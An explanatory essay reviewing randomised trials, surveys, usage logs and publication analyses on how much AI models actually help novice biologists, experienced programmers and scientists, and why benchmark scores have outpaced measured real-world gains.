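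The most informative of these studies are randomised trials, which use chance to decide who works with AI or which tasks are done with it. This tends to balance skill and motivation between the groups, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In 2025, exam scores suggested that AI would be very useful to a beginner in a biology laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to solve practical problems in virology, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialties.

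In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. The three core tasks modelled the main steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

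Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment. During the study, 76 people could use the internet but not AI, while 77 could use both. The AI group had the frontier models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
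|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the sequence in the internet group, which had no AI, and four did in the AI group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes for a significant difference at the 5% level. The trial contradicts the large benefit that forecasters expected, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

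Other results point to a moderate benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The team tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the team estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

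Models from the same period made a much larger difference to written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people without science backgrounds answered biology questions, some from HLE, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did programming tasks either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests with an expert comparison.

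The two studies measured different things, accuracy on questions and success at laboratory tasks, and their participants differed too. The exam study was also less rigorous. Its participants knew which condition they were in, and the team stopped collecting HLE answers early because some people had found the questions online. Still, the effect was fourfold in one study and perhaps 1.4-fold in the other, which is a wide gap for models of about the same age.

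Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from who asks the questions. Experts write exam questions in precise technical language, and an expert can recognise a bad answer and ask a better follow-up, but a novice may be unable to do either. In the DNA-assembly task, models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Some of the necessary skill is also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

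The participants may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. However, people in the laboratory trial who used AI more did no better at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against poor use as an explanation, because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

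Current models could well produce a different result, but the trial remains useful as a comparison from a single period, when exam scores poorly predicted how much a novice would gain in the lab. The exams may still have measured the models' knowledge correctly.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

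Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when METR allowed them to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while specialists in economics had predicted a cut of 39% and specialists in machine learning a cut of 38%. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The size of the slowdown depends on how analysts summarise the data. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that the same trial supports both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". The 19% is an average of proportional changes, in which a short task counts as much as a long one, whereas total hours depend mostly on the long tasks. One measure can show a saving while the other shows a slowdown. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour task to half an hour but stretches a ten-hour task to 15. The average proportional change (the geometric mean) is a 13% saving,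 yet the total rises from 11 hours to 15.5, or 41%.

The reanalysis also recalculated the interval with a method intended for small samples. The new interval, −0.2% to 41.6%, just includes zero, so with only 16 developers it is uncertain whether AI slowed them down. But both intervals exclude the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

The result doesn't apply to all programming. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) cites an earlier randomised experiment in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot significantly reduced the time a task took. METR's developers knew their projects very well, which probably left less for an assistant to contribute. Their projects may also have had demanding standards, and code that passes automatic tests often isn't good enough for maintainers to accept.

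METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so neither result excludes zero.

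METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made developers more likely to refuse. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

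Withheld tasks can hide most of a real benefit. Imagine that a developer submits tasks making up 70% of the normal workload, measured in hours without AI, and that AI saves 4% of the time on them. The developer keeps back the remaining 30%, on which AI would save 60%. The trial would find a 4% saving, but the saving across all the work would be

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 60% = 20.8%.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It thinks AI probably helped them more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more. The tools in the second trial are now at least a year old.

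### What scientists report

Surveys reach many more researchers than trials do, and they suggest large time savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research.

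Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. If the average saving of seven hours doesn't already account for checking, a scientist in that group who saved the average amount would keep less than five and a quarter hours.

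A growing backlog could mean that AI produces good ideas faster than laboratories can test them, or that it produces many that aren't worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not examined the hypotheses' quality, though many seemed worth considering. About half the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. More hypotheses for safer projects might lead to more papers without more important discoveries.

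These answers can't establish how much AI speeds up research. Scientists had to guess how long the week's work would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's study misjudged even whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, though they had just finished their tasks. The survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Hours saved also don't measure whether the results were right.

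Estimates of productivity also depend on the question asked. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median estimates were a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of respondents' work, depending on the question, and a 3 times increase in speed. Value can rise less than speed because people do extra work that matters less. For example, someone who makes charts three times as fast may produce three charts where one was enough. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

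### Usage logs and acknowledgements

Company logs record what scientists ask for without relying on their memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

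Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), use of Claude across fields and tasks followed a measure of what AI can do in theory, and did not match the tasks that researchers consider most important for discovery. This mildly supports measures of capability, since scientists seem to use AI where it can help. It also means that heavy use may not produce many discoveries if scientists still do the hardest parts of a project without AI.

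Each company has data only on its own customers and has an interest in showing that its product is useful. Logs also end when the scientist closes the window, so when someone asks no follow-up question, researchers can't tell from the log whether that person accepted the answer, checked it elsewhere or gave up on it.

Published papers provide evidence of AI use that doesn't come from the companies. About 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, according to Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*. In their summary of the data, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart say biologists use language models for tasks that include reviewing literature, writing and coding.

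Actual use is probably far higher than disclosed use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates from word frequencies that 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained an excess of vocabulary typical of language models by the end of 2025. This estimate and the earlier disclosure figure cover different collections of papers, so their ratio isn't a disclosure rate. But Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* reports a study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu in which only one in 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use disclosed it.

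To turn word counts into a share of papers, an analyst must know how often authors would have used the same words if language models had never come out. Nobody has been able to observe that since November 2022, so every estimate has to model it. This caution comes from a paper on astronomy that telescoper (2026) recommends in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*. The same paper estimates that over half of recent papers had help from language models.

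Neither method measures how much the AI contributed. Kobak's estimate is 68% for paragraphs in the discussion section and 32% for those in the methods section, which suggests a good deal of help with prose. A biologist who asked a model to polish the English and one who asked it to choose the experiment may write the same acknowledgement. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

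### Why benchmark gains have outrun economic effects

AI's scores on many benchmarks have risen much faster than its visible effect on the economy. Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI attribute the gap largely to the benchmarks. Designers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models, rather than to match what a person does at work. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the test. The rise in HLE scores from about 3% to 60%, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular share of a job.

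Epoch's explanation also includes a threshold, the point at which a model can finish a task without a person having to fix its work. An employer may gain little from the model before that point, then quickly adopt it for that task, as with Epoch's basic charts.

The rival explanation is that the models are already useful, but people need time to learn how to use them, and organisations have to train staff, change procedures and invest in whatever now causes the delay. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a global survey in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, while only 27% felt adequately trained. Codreanu and colleagues similarly expect AI's final effect on science to depend on how research tasks fit together and on investment in removing the new bottlenecks. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated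 ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

There is evidence for both explanations. Models did worse on Epoch's professional tasks than an employee would, and slow adoption can't account for that because the models worked alone. Slow learning helps explain why novices with AI scored below the AI alone on biology questions. But adoption isn't always slow. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, as models began to settle well-known open problems. Authors may also have become more willing to disclose AI use, but the speed of the increase fits Epoch's threshold better than a long period of learning. Delays outside the model probably matter more in experimental science, where a proof checker can't replace the experiment.

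### When a weak effect is compatible with a good exam

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, 40 for reading, analysis and writing and 60 for experiments. An exam correctly identifies a model that does the desk work five times as fast, so the 40 days become eight. The whole project takes 68 days, which makes it 1.47 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

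1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still need 60 days, so a laboratory could never complete more than 1.67 times as many projects. If only 30% of laboratories used the model, and each completed 1.47 times as many projects, output across the field would rise by about 14%. Failed experiments, changes in funding and delays in publication could easily hide an increase of that size for a year or two, even though the exam had measured the model's desk work correctly.

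Finding that AI greatly helps scientists in their work wouldn't prove that GPQA is a valid measure of research ability. Scientists use AI heavily for reading and writing, so a model could save them many hours by producing good summaries and clear prose, which GPQA doesn't test.

To test whether exam scores predict how much a model helps researchers, a trial would need several models with clearly different scores and a group without AI. Comparing one model with no AI shows whether that model helps, but not whether a higher-scoring model would help more. The researchers using AI would work in the same harness without knowing which model they had. They would practice for weeks before the first measurement and be measured again some months later with the same models. If the benefit grew between measurements, the researchers' lack of skill with AI had been limiting it.

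METR's experience is a reason to give everyone the same assigned tasks, so that participants can't withhold the ones best suited to AI. The tasks should run from choosing an experiment to reporting it. The organisers would record total working time, including time spent checking work, and separately record time spent waiting for equipment. Experts who didn't know which condition produced each result would grade the results and look for serious errors. Each model would also attempt the tasks alone where possible.

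If the higher-scoring models did better work alone but helped people no more than lower-scoring ones did, the problem would be how people use the models or delays elsewhere. But if they did no better alone, the exam would have failed to predict even the models' own research work. An ordinary comparison of economic output with benchmark scores can't show which of these happened.

To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 40% and 50%, such a trial would need about 390 people for each model. The laboratory trial had 77 people in its AI group. Fewer people would be needed if each did several short tasks with different models, but they would carry over what they learned from one model to the next, and short tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult.
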